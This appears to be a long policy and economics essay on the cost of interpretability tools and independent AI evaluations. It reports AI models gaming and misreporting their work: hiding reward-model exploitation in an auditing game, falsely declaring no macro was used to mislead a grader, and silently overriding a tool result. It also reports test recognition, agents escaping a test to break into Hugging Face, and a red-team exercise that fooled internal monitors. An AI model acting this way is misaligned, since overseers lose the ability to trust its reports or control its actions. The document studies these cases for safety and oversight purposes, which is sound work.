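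Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present one of the less resource-intensive tools, a "lens" that uses a single table of numbers to convert a layer's activations into a list of likely words. To fit the table, researchers measure how small changes in the activations affect the model's later computations, then average the results over many positions in the text, discarding the noisiest groups. A new model needs new tables, but researchers don't have to train a second language model to make them, and using the lens takes little more compute than using a probe.

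All this text is easier to read than a list of latents, but it is also too easy to believe. NLAs make false statements at a substantial rate about the passage the model is reading, and more training doesn't reduce that rate. Given a text on Korean historical records, one NLA named a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims are more likely to be right if they concern the general theme rather than details, or if they recur at several neighbouring tokens. An auditor can catch a false quotation by checking the transcript, but a false statement about the model's intentions is much harder to catch. The cost of corroborating such statements by other methods belongs in m, and may well exceed the 25 cents. If two researchers each earning $300,000 a year spend a week confirming a single finding, their salaries for that week come to about $11,500.

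### Searching for a planted motive

The hardest test of these tools so far is a game that Anthropic devised in 2025. Its researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 kinds of answer that are supposedly overrated by reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Some were silly, such as recipes with chocolate in them, and some were harmful, such as answers that avoid recommending a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these and to hide that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model behaves oddly because it is exploiting known flaws in reward models.

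Three of the four teams of researchers that played first found the motive. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. Success in these early games depended heavily on access to the training data. AI agents that played later could win with an SAE trained on the same invented documents as the target, but not with one trained only on other text. The successful SAE may have been mainly an elaborate way to search for incriminating documents.

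For a harder version, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an SAE and an NLA only on general text. They gave various combinations of tools to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could also talk to the target. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the motive in 12 to 15% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Agents without an NLA found it in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none that pointed to reward models, and it didn't reliably help in any combination.

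At those rates, an agent with an NLA needs about seven or eight runs per success, and an agent without one needs more than 33. A run with the NLA could therefore cost four times as much and still be the cheaper way to find the motive. But in 20 runs with the NLA, an auditor should expect two or three correct reports and 17 or 18 wrong ones, and in a real audit they would have no answer key to tell them apart. The NLA also had an advantage that most real NLAs would share, because it started as a copy of a model that had been trained on the invented documents.

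The NLA mainly helped the agents explain the behaviour. They could find the model's odd habits by talking to it, and the NLA did not significantly increase the number they noticed. Its usefulness also depended on which layer it read. The output of an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the target often mentioned individual habits but never the link with reward models, whereas the output of one trained just before the midpoint did mention that link. An auditor who doesn't know which layer to read may have to pay for several NLAs.

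Sometimes a plain text search worked best. Agents that could search only the text from the model's initial training found the Oxford documents almost at once, and an NLA didn't help them. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they expected the fault to be in the later stages and looked there, but an NLA improved their results.

### What the tools added to real audits

Tools are easier to score on planted motives than on real faults, but their value depends on how well they help with real faults. Anthropic has published several examples from its checks before release. Ordinary testing showed that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's text mentioned the language long before the reply began, as though the model had classed the user as a non-native English speaker. This shortened the search for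 the cause by leading the researchers to look for training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer, and they found them.

In another case, automated behavioural tests showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored what its tools reported. The researchers gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. A separate method that traces which latents influence an answer supported this explanation.

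In a more worrying case, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its program declaring that it hadn't. Nothing in its written output explained the line, but the NLA's text described it as a way to mislead the grader.

The broadest result concerns models that recognise tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the NLA to transcripts from 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6 and counted the transcripts in which it produced text about being evaluated for at least one of 50 sampled tokens. The share was above 5% in ten evaluations, and in seven of those the model had never written that it suspected a test. Anthropic reports that the share was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% on real conversations that users had agreed to share. These percentages are useful for comparing evaluations,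 but they don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

In one evaluation, however, which gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 wrote about its suspicions more often than the NLA detected them. The 50 sampled tokens usually missed the short passage where the model did so, and the NLA did not detect the suspicions even from the tokens next to that passage.

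### Can interpretability rule out deception?

Amodei still hopes that looking inside models could reliably reveal deception. Nanda once shared that hope but now doubts it. He accepts that a clever model could give reassuring answers in any conversation, but thinks people forget to be as suspicious of tools that look inside. SAEs leave part of every activation unexplained, and without a known correct explanation to check against, researchers can't tell how much of what they missed was important. A model's workings may also include a long tail of special cases that no simple description covers. And a sufficiently capable model might learn to compute in ways the tools can't read.

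Nanda's most persuasive point is that an auditor learns more from a tool that finds a plan to deceive than from one that finds nothing. When a tool finds nothing, the auditor needs to know how much of the model it covers, and whether 99% is enough or 99.99% would be, and nobody can answer that. OpenAI's results for GPT-4 support him, since even the largest SAE lost information that the model needed.

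He is just as pessimistic about behavioural tests of systems far more intelligent than people, and admits that AI researchers might find new methods. He concludes that interpretability should be one layer of defence among several. An inaccurate layer can still be useful if it fails in different cases from the others. If behavioural tests miss 30 of every 100 faults, an interpretability tool misses 70, and their failures are unrelated, both will miss only 21. If the tool finds only faults that the tests also find, the total missed stays at 30. The evaluations of Opus 4.6 suggest that the failures are at least partly unrelated, because the NLA and the model's own writing each revealed suspicions that the other missed.

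Anthropic has come to a similar view. Lindsey writes that its interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain models completely, which has proved difficult, towards work that should help with safety within 18 months. Translating activations into text has proved easier, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production. In May the company called NLAs too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training, so these monitors presumably use a cheaper version or read only a small part of the traffic. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

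Demand for interpretability tools is growing nonetheless. Lindsey lists incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, after which investigators needed to know what the model had been "thinking". He also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, also warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. If rival methods start to miss more faults, an interpretability tool becomes better value in cost per fault, even if it doesn't improve.

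### Replacement or addition

The audits of Claude used interpretability in addition to other tests. Behavioural testing revealed that the model had ignored the calculator result, the NLA suggested why, and further experiments confirmed the explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend this order, using the NLA as a convenient source of hypotheses and then testing them with other, possibly more expensive, methods. A tool used this way replaces almost none of the existing testing, so its savings can't cover its cost. Its value is in helping to trace faults such as the mistranslated training data, which might otherwise have taken much longer.

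Cheap tools can replace expensive ones more readily in monitoring, where they can reduce how often the expensive ones have to run. Suppose a developer checks a million conversations a day, and reading 50 tokens of each with an NLA costs 25 cents per conversation. Reading them all costs $250,000 a day. If a probe scores every conversation first and passes on the most suspicious 1%, the NLA cost falls to $2,500 a day. Nanda suggests a similar arrangement, in which a language model reads the written reasoning whenever a probe raises an alarm. The saving is worthwhile only if the probe catches most of what matters, and the probe can catch only properties that someone thought to train it to detect.

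Some jobs can be done more cheaply without an NLA. To find out whether a model recognised a test, an auditor could ask it afterwards whether the conversation looked like an evaluation, which takes only a few tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because the question might prompt the model to notice clues it had missed the first time, and because a deceptive model could lie. Asking would probably be better value if the model were known to be honest, but auditors can't assume honesty in a model they are checking for deceit, so they have a reason to pay for both.

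## The price of an independent evaluation and who pays it

The break-even formula compares the cost of an interpretability tool with b, the price of an outside check of one model. Outside evaluators seldom publish what they charge or spend. The best-known figures are for an emergency and come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies the risks of the most advanced models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days in OpenAI's offices. In a proposal dated 14 October 2026, METR said it spent about $400,000 in API credits (prepaid use of AI models) over those six days. It estimated that a rigorous two-month investigation would cost over $10 million.

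Those prices are for investigating an incident rather than running a routine test. A routine test starts from a list of tasks and ends when the model has tried them, whereas an investigator has to find out what happened before knowing what to ask. Even with $400,000, the investigators got an incomplete answer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that they couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. At the same daily rate, two months of credits would cost about $4 million, so METR's estimate evidently allows for more people, heavier use of AI, or both.

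### The parts of the bill

An ordinary evaluation has at least five parts, whose costs return at different levels:

| Part | When the cost returns | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Building the tests | When models outgrow the old ones | Longer and harder tasks |
| Running them | With each model | Length of the tasks, number of attempts |
| Reading the transcripts | With each model | Length and number of transcripts |
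| Expert staff | With each assessment | Open-ended questions |
| Secure access | Mostly once per evaluator, plus some work for each developer | Sensitivity of the information |

Building the tests is the closest of these to a fixed cost, since the same tests can be run on later models, but tests go out of date too as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tracks the length of task that models complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length was about an hour in March 2025. It now doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year, and the best public models have reached 27 hours on METR's newer tasks.

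Once every model passes a test, the evaluator has to write a harder one and measure how long it takes people. Suppose three people attempt each of 100 tasks at $100 an hour (an invented rate). Their time costs $30,000 if each task takes an hour and $810,000 if each takes 27 hours. So testing, the rival method in the break-even formula, also has a fixed cost, which recurs as models improve. An evaluator can spread that cost over every developer's models.

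Two benchmarks from 2025 show how widely the price of a test can vary. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran agents built on nine models through nine sets of tasks, including coding and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. For *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues had agents try to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers. A 12-hour attempt at one paper with OpenAI's o1 model cost about $400, plus $66 to have another model grade it. Attempting all 20 papers cost about $8,000 before grading.

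Long agent runs are expensive partly because, at each step, the model has to process everything that has happened so far. If each of k steps adds s tokens, the model processes s + 2s + … + ks tokens, or sk(k + 1)/2 in total. With 1,000 tokens per step, 50 steps take about 1.3 million tokens and 500 steps take about 125 million, almost a hundred times as many. Developers reduce this cost by storing earlier calculations and having agents summarise their own work, but longer tasks still cost more.

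Evaluators also need many runs to find rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. That costs $6,000 at $2 per run, but $1.2 million at $400 per run. Evaluators mostly can't afford the higher amount, so they may test short tasks thoroughly and long ones hardly at all, even though the incidents of 2026 involved agents working for long periods.

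Someone then has to read the results, because an agent may have passed by cheating. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or to appear to have finished. A person who reads 20,000 tokens an hour would need 25 hours to read a transcript of 500,000 tokens. A language model could read it for $2.50, at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, but METR's experience at OpenAI is a reason to be cautious about trusting the model's reading.

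No evaluator seems to have published a price for a routine pre-release test, such as those METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so any figure is a guess. Suppose four people work for four weeks at the $300,000 salary assumed earlier, and make 2,000 short runs at $2 each and 100 long ones at $400 each. Staff would cost $92,000 and the runs $44,000, for a total of $136,000. That is close to the $100,000 invented for b in the break-even example. Most of the total is salaries, so cheaper computing wouldn't lower it much, but it would rise quickly if the evaluators had to make thousands of long runs.

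The cost of security is easy to overlook, but evaluators need it because they hold secrets that thieves would like. METR's *Update on Security at METR* (2026) reports that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, METR saw attackers systematically probing its systems, including a failed attempt to reach internal data through a page that staff had accidentally exposed. METR believes that the attackers got no sensitive information, but it spent more on security afterwards. An organisation with three employees needs much the same defences as one with a hundred, so security is hardest for small newcomers to afford.

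### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators have usually tested a model from outside the developer, by sending it tasks through the same kind of connection that customers use. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, generally in its offices, with nearly the same access as an employee. This arrangement lets the developer protect its secrets with physical controls, and lets the evaluator examine things that can't be moved outside the company, such as the systems that monitor its own AI agents.

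Anthropic and METR have tried several depths of access. The salary costs below use the same assumed $300,000.

| METR's work on Anthropic | What METR could use | Estimated salaries |
|---|---|---|
| Review of part of the August 2026 risk report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Unknown, though METR called the review relatively lightweight |
| Test of monitoring systems, March 2026 | Some of the internal systems, for three weeks | $17,000 for one person |
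| Assessment of AI-driven research, October 2026 | A private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data | Unknown |
| Embedded team, since October 2026 | Company equipment and internal tools, with employee-like access | $1.8 million a year for six people |

The second of these looks like good value. One METR employee, playing the part of a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. METR added that the monitors would have caught a real model almost at once if they had also been reading its notes, as they would in practice. In October 2026 METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks and also found new weaknesses. Even including computing and management, each fault found this way probably cost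 far less than one found by running thousands of long tasks.

Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. This would make evaluation a fixed annual cost per company, regardless of how many models the company releases. A permanent team of six costs $1.8 million a year, which averages $600,000 per model if the developer releases three models and $60,000 if it releases thirty. METR likewise argues in its progress report that assessing a company periodically is much more promising for risks from misaligned models than assessing one model at its public release. Its first such report drew on internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

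The developer also has costs, because its staff have to answer questions, arrange access and check drafts for secrets, which can delay other work. Charnock and colleagues suggest saving time with standard contracts and a designated contact at the company. They also suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated projects, and making them wait before they take a job with a competitor. These precautions also cost money, and a waiting period may make it harder to recruit evaluators who could earn more at a developer.

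### The suppliers

METR is the most prominent supplier, and its money comes largely from donors. In August 2026 it reported commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, and it had earlier support through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme. The $71 million would cover seven investigations at $10 million each. METR discloses that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also given it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

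Accenture, a consulting company, and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in connection with their joint work on embedded evaluation, or at least $400 million a year between them if spread evenly. A non-profit that relies on gifts will struggle to outbid them for staff. The total is not the price of an evaluation, though, and comparing it directly with METR's budget would be misleading.

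Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, as an evaluator, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. Government institutes do similar work at public expense. METR is working with the AI Security Institute in Britain and gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office. METR has also released Hawk, its software for running evaluations on a large scale, which at least one government unit uses. Organisations that adopt Hawk don't have to write their own software for this, but they still have to pay for computing and staff.

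Conventional auditors want a share of this market. The AICPA, a professional body for American accountants, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, have combined an established type of security audit with technical tests of agents. They will repeat the tests every quarter, so what a customer pays depends on how long the testing continues, not on the number of models.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, released on 29 September 2026, should increase demand for independent evaluations. The companies that signed it pledged to monitor risks, set up internal controls and work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not say who qualifies as an evaluator, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different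 quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the gap she describes is real. She also warns that if an assessment costs too much for small developers, part of the market will go unchecked.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research describing auditors who lack shared standards, tools and protections, and who mostly work in well-resourced places. People from poorer countries seldom take part. Legal risk is another barrier, and it has little to do with computing. Researchers who probe a model without permission can lose their access or face legal threats, so some academics have called for a "safe harbour", a legal protection for evaluators who act in good faith.

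### Who should pay the evaluator

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to hire and pay its own evaluator, as companies do with financial auditors. The developer has the money, and the cost falls on whoever creates the risk. But the evaluator then has a reason to be lenient, since a harsh report may send the developer to a more accommodating competitor. Evaluators can end up approving models with little scrutiny. Illinois will require large developers to retain an auditor every year, so who hires and pays the evaluator will soon matter for legal compliance.

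*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a field experiment by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, suggests how serious the problem can be. It studied pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Factories ordinarily chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck part of their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution. Because these changes were made together, the experiment doesn't show how much the change in payment achieved on its own. Judging whether a model might deceive its users is also much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, so an AI auditor has more room to be generous without lying outright.

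A pool for AI could work similarly. Suppose ten developers each pay $5 million a year into a fund that assigns and pays the evaluators. An evaluator could then anger one developer without losing income, whereas an evaluator paid directly by four equal customers would lose a quarter of its income if one left. Brundage and colleagues discuss pools run by a regulator, levies on the industry and payment by insurers. An insurer has a direct interest in an accurate report, because it will pay for the damage if the report is wrong. Payment by insurers only works for risks they are willing to cover, and Brundage and colleagues ask governments to settle which AI risks insurers may exclude.

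Taxpayers could pay for evaluation instead, and already do at government institutes. That removes the commercial conflict of interest but introduces political pressure, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise or move quickly enough. Donors can move faster, but they can also lose interest, and their gifts may not grow with the amount of testing needed.

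None of these payment schemes determines who controls access. If a developer can cut off an evaluator's access next month, the evaluator has nearly as much reason to soften its criticism when donors fund it as when the developer does. Free tokens also make an evaluator dependent on the developer, though to a lesser degree. If an evaluator uses $400,000 worth of them in a week, losing them could end a project even if it could still pay its staff. A pooled fund would therefore do more good if the developers that pay into it also had to guarantee access and could not withdraw it because they disliked a finding.

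### Capture, staffing and redaction

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. The essay appeared shortly after Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and compared them with the supervisors who work inside banks. SE Gyges objects that a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it. SE Gyges also considers METR's staff too close to the people they assess. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to staff at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those staff. SE Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to step aside.

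To keep evaluations independent, Anthropic says its evaluators should know how evaluations can go wrong, hold no equity in the company, and not depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions cover financial ties but not friendships. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture also fits poorly with them, because Accenture plans to invest $1 billion alongside the company it evaluates and so has a lot to lose from a dispute.

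The best evidence that METR is independent is that it has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, contrary to the company's conclusion. A captured evaluator could have kept quiet about that. Still, one disagreement doesn't prove independence, and this one came alongside agreement that the overall risk was low.

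The complaint about staffing is harder to dispute because evaluators make it themselves. *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and similar organisations are "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development, and are struggling to build benchmarks fast enough, to read and answer developers' safety claims, and to carry out all the assessments that companies and governments request. New money and recruits have since brought some relief. But $71 million can't quickly produce hundreds of people who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one, and every developer that agrees to host a team adds to the demand for them.

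The third complaint is about redaction, where the terms vary between assessments. Anthropic had the right to veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or remove any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes at its suggestion. METR had better terms for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because it could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it was confidential and could speed up other developers.

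That explanation is reasonable, but readers can't check it. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still have to take METR's word for how the missing evidence supports those conclusions, which matters more because METR writes that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The problem remains with the embedded team. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Charnock and colleagues would give developers a narrow right to remove sensitive information but leave editorial control with the evaluator, so that nobody could cut a finding just because it was embarrassing.

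Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives another reason to publish as much as possible. Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face incident, argues that if evaluators show their methods and evidence, other scientists can judge which of them are competent, and developers will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. She also doubts that "auditing" is the right word yet, because developers' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify and evaluators need to produce new evidence, as scientists do. If she is right, evaluation will be hard to price, because no one can say in advance how many experiments an open question will take. She concedes that limited staff and redactions rule out perfect openness, and that METR didn't release the prompts or code behind that report.

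### Whether companies act on the findings

An independent evaluation is worth paying for only if it changes something. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, Belfer Center, 2026) reviewed 449 reports on leading models, published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. It identified 1,120 distinct findings, of which 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the developers' own standards. Of the 179 that met the review's criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate response on the public record. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

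These figures probably understate how much companies do in response to findings. A company counted as responding only if it announced a specific fix, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly linked it to the finding. A developer that fixed the fault without announcing it would count as having done nothing, and developers have reasons not to publicize security flaws in particular. Some companies may also have addressed several findings with one fix without naming any of them.

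The public record still matters for judging value for money. If only 25 of 179 significant findings led to a documented response, each documented response cost about seven times as much as each finding. An evaluator could lower that ratio by getting developers to respond to more findings, even if it found no more faults. Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing faults and following up, like those for food, drugs and aircraft. Charnock and colleagues propose that a named senior employee be responsible for replying to each report, that the developer publish a plan, and that serious unresolved problems go to the board and eventually to a government body.

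Two recent cases look more encouraging. OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when METR and Redwood Research began testing its monitoring. In October 2026, it reported in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. On 10 November, five days after METR published its disagreement with Anthropic, Anthropic announced in a filing to investors that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed this to what it expected from future models, not to what it had observed in current ones. METR's work may have influenced both decisions, though either company might have acted anyway. The evaluators in both cases also had unusually deep access, whereas most of the reports in the Belfer Center's sample predate embedded evaluation.

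### Shared tools or the developer's tools

Judging by the estimates above, interpretability tools could make it modestly cheaper to become an auditor. Staff accounted for two-thirds of the $136,000 cost of the invented routine test. A free suite of SAEs saves an auditor the cost of training one, about $2,000 for a model the size of Gemma 2 9B, but doesn't address legal risk, security or the need for permission. Using the suite might even increase the total cost, since confirming one suspicious reading could cost $11,500.

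The tools could save more by reducing the number of long runs. Suppose a dangerous tendency shows in a model's behaviour once in 1,000 attempts, but a tool detects a sign of it once in 100. An auditor would then need about 300 runs instead of 3,000 for the same 95% chance of seeing it, and at $400 per run the cost would fall from $1.2 million to $120,000. These figures are invented, and nobody has shown that any tool performs this well on real faults. The idea is plausible because Anthropic found suspicions in Claude Opus 4.6 that did not appear in its written output.

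For the largest closed models, an auditor would probably have to borrow the developer's tool. A lean suite for a model that cost $500 million to train would cost $1 million by the earlier estimate, more than seven times the hypothetical price of the whole routine test. The auditor also couldn't train one without access to the model's internals. Borrowing cuts the auditor's fixed cost to zero, but it means the developer has chosen which layers to cover, what text to train on and which latents to label. Those choices can determine what an auditor sees, as the choice of layer did in Anthropic's game with the planted motive.

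Even if the developer is entirely honest, when an auditor reruns the developer's own tool, the clean result will be very weak evidence that the model has no faults. Developers use their tools during training and fix the problems they find, so by the time an auditor arrives, the faults the tool can detect are mostly gone, and those that remain are disproportionately ones it can't detect.

An embedded auditor could avoid some of this by bringing code instead of borrowing a finished tool. The developer would supply the computing and access to the parameters, and the auditor would choose the layers and the training text. Much of the software is already free, but somebody would have to pay the million dollars for computing on a leading model, which is an argument for covering it from the pooled fund. For less money, an auditor could secretly plant a fault in a copy of the model and test whether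 the developer's tool finds it. If the tool missed the fault, the auditor would know not to rely on it when it finds nothing wrong with the real model.

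## How the cost structure changes developers' incentives

Auditors can recommend a check, but the developer usually decides whether to run it before releasing a model. A developer that thinks only of its own profit should run the check if

p × d × L > c + wD

Here p is the probability that the model has a serious fault that other tests missed, d is the chance that the check finds it, and L is what the developer would lose by releasing it. On the other side, c is the cost of checking this model, w is the number of weeks the check delays the release, and D is the profit lost per week. The fixed cost of building the tool doesn't appear, because the developer can't get that money back by skipping the check. The cost of refitting the tool is part of c, so it counts for every model.

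Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 2%, d is 30% and L is $50 million. The check then avoids an expected loss of $300,000. As in the earlier break-even example, the tool cost $1 million to build and reading it costs $20,000 per model. A week's delay costs $2 million.

| Tool | Money for this release | Cost of delay | Total | Worth running? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits unchanged, no delay | $20,000 | 0 | $20,000 | Yes |
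| Repeat share 0.4, no delay | $420,000 | 0 | $420,000 | No |
| Repeat share 0.1, half a day's delay | $120,000 | $143,000 | $263,000 | Yes |
| Fits unchanged, a week's delay | $20,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,020,000 | No |

In this example, the developer skips the check if the repeat share is above 0.28. A share of 0.4 is therefore enough to make the developer skip it, although the tool finds just as many faults as before. The fixed cost matters earlier, when the developer decides whether to build the tool. If the tool fits every model unchanged and causes no delay, the developer gains $280,000 per release and needs four releases to recover the $1 million fixed cost.

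Delaying a release can cost more than all the computing in the earlier sections. If a week's delay costs $2 million, the estimated $130,000 of computing for Gemma Scope is less than the cost of half a day's delay. Training Anthropic's text-writing tool, the NLA, for one layer of Gemma 3 27B took about $1,700 of computing but a day and a half, which would cost $430,000 if a release had to wait for it. A developer should therefore be willing to pay for extra chips to get the result overnight. It should also prefer tools that it can train on an early snapshot of the model while other work continues, so that the training doesn't hold up the release.

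A fault can also harm people other than the developer. If it would cost them $5 billion, the check avoids $30 million of expected harm, easily enough to justify a week's wait, but the developer counts only its own $300,000. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this a typical market failure and adds that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors.

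*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies that pressure in a model of three competing developers. Each developer accepts another month's delay only if it cuts the cumulative hazard, a measure of total catastrophic risk, by at least 0.083. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, a cut of 0.0025 would be enough. Most of the difference comes from the commercial prize for arriving early, and a little comes from each developer counting only a third of the danger it adds. Gan set the strength of the contest to make the developers race at an assumed speed, so the 0.083 follows from that assumption rather than from measurement.

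How much a delay matters to a developer may also depend on its position in the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe alternative. Their choices depended on their position in the race, not on the level of risk or their general attitude to risk. If companies behave the same way, a developer that has fallen behind may skip even a cheap check, and better evidence of danger may not change its decision.

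### The safety tax

A safety tax is what a developer gives up for safety in money, time or performance. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) credits the term to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. *Safety tax functions*, a forum essay, expresses the tax as the ratio of total spending on safety to total spending on capability, and describes two extremes. One is a "once-and-done" problem such as fire in buildings, where fire-resistant materials work even in much larger buildings than their inventors had in mind. The other is an ongoing problem such as computer security, where each new system gives attackers new openings. Many problems are a mixture, with large initial spending on research followed by a small permanent cost.

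A tool with a repeat share of zero would be close to a one-time cost, and its share of total spending would shrink as developers built more models. Tools that always cost 2% of a model's training would be a permanent tax. The essay argues that the highest tax ever needed matters more than the long-run rate, because developers find it harder to agree on a large sacrifice than on a small one. It predicts that the peak will come before the research is finished. If that's right, a low repeat share in ten years wouldn't help developers who have to pay for the research now.

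Some forms of interpretability would also reduce performance. Anthropic once tested a change to the model's structure that encouraged each neuron to represent a single concept. *Interpretability isn't Free*, an older forum post, argues that such changes should make a model of a given size less capable, since superposition is useful to it. Every user would then get slightly worse performance on every query. SAEs and probes avoid this loss because they don't change the model.

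### Spending a limited budget

A developer may have a rough limit on what it will sacrifice for safety. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, the developer spends that budget on the measures that reduce risk most per unit of cost. In the invented example, reading the model with a finished tool costs $20,000 and lowers the risk of releasing a serious fault by 0.6 percentage points (30% of 2%), or 0.3 points per $10,000. If an outside test costs $100,000 and lowers the risk by one point, or 0.1 points per $10,000, the developer should buy the reading first. With a repeat share of 0.4, the reading lowers the risk by only about 0.014 points per $10,000 and ranks last. Redwood's model works with both fixed and per-model costs, but only costs the developer has yet to pay affect the ranking. It can also count lost time, since one of Redwood's definitions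 of usefulness is the developer's speed of progress.

Redwood Research considers two situations. In one, a developer shares the safety researchers' concerns but is in a hurry, perhaps because a reckless competitor is a year behind. In the other, the developer cares less, but employees or others can win concessions up to a certain cost. In both cases, cheaper tools lead to more safety.

The model fails when the pressure comes from people who judge safety differently. A developer that wants to satisfy regulators, the public or its own poorly informed staff will choose measures that impress them. A large published suite of SAEs might impress them even if nobody used it before a release, while a dull but effective monitor might not. Redwood thinks these cases may matter more, so it favours measures that outsiders can test and that still work when the company isn't very sincere about them.

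*Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (Gooen, 2026) argues that the usual objection to expensive safety measures, that a rival can skip them and charge less, assumes the developer applies them to everything the model does. If one action in a thousand costs 100 times as much as usual, the total cost rises by just under 10%. If one action in a hundred does, the total roughly doubles, so the developer has to identify the dangerous actions quite precisely. Gooen suggests arranging the work so that few actions are critical, just as companies let only a few employees move money out of the bank.

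This makes costs per query more bearable, including those of an NLA that writes 500 tokens for each one it reads. It also avoids most of the delay, because checking happens while the model is in use. But the developer still pays the full cost of refitting the tool, even to read one conversation.

### Races to build the most capable model

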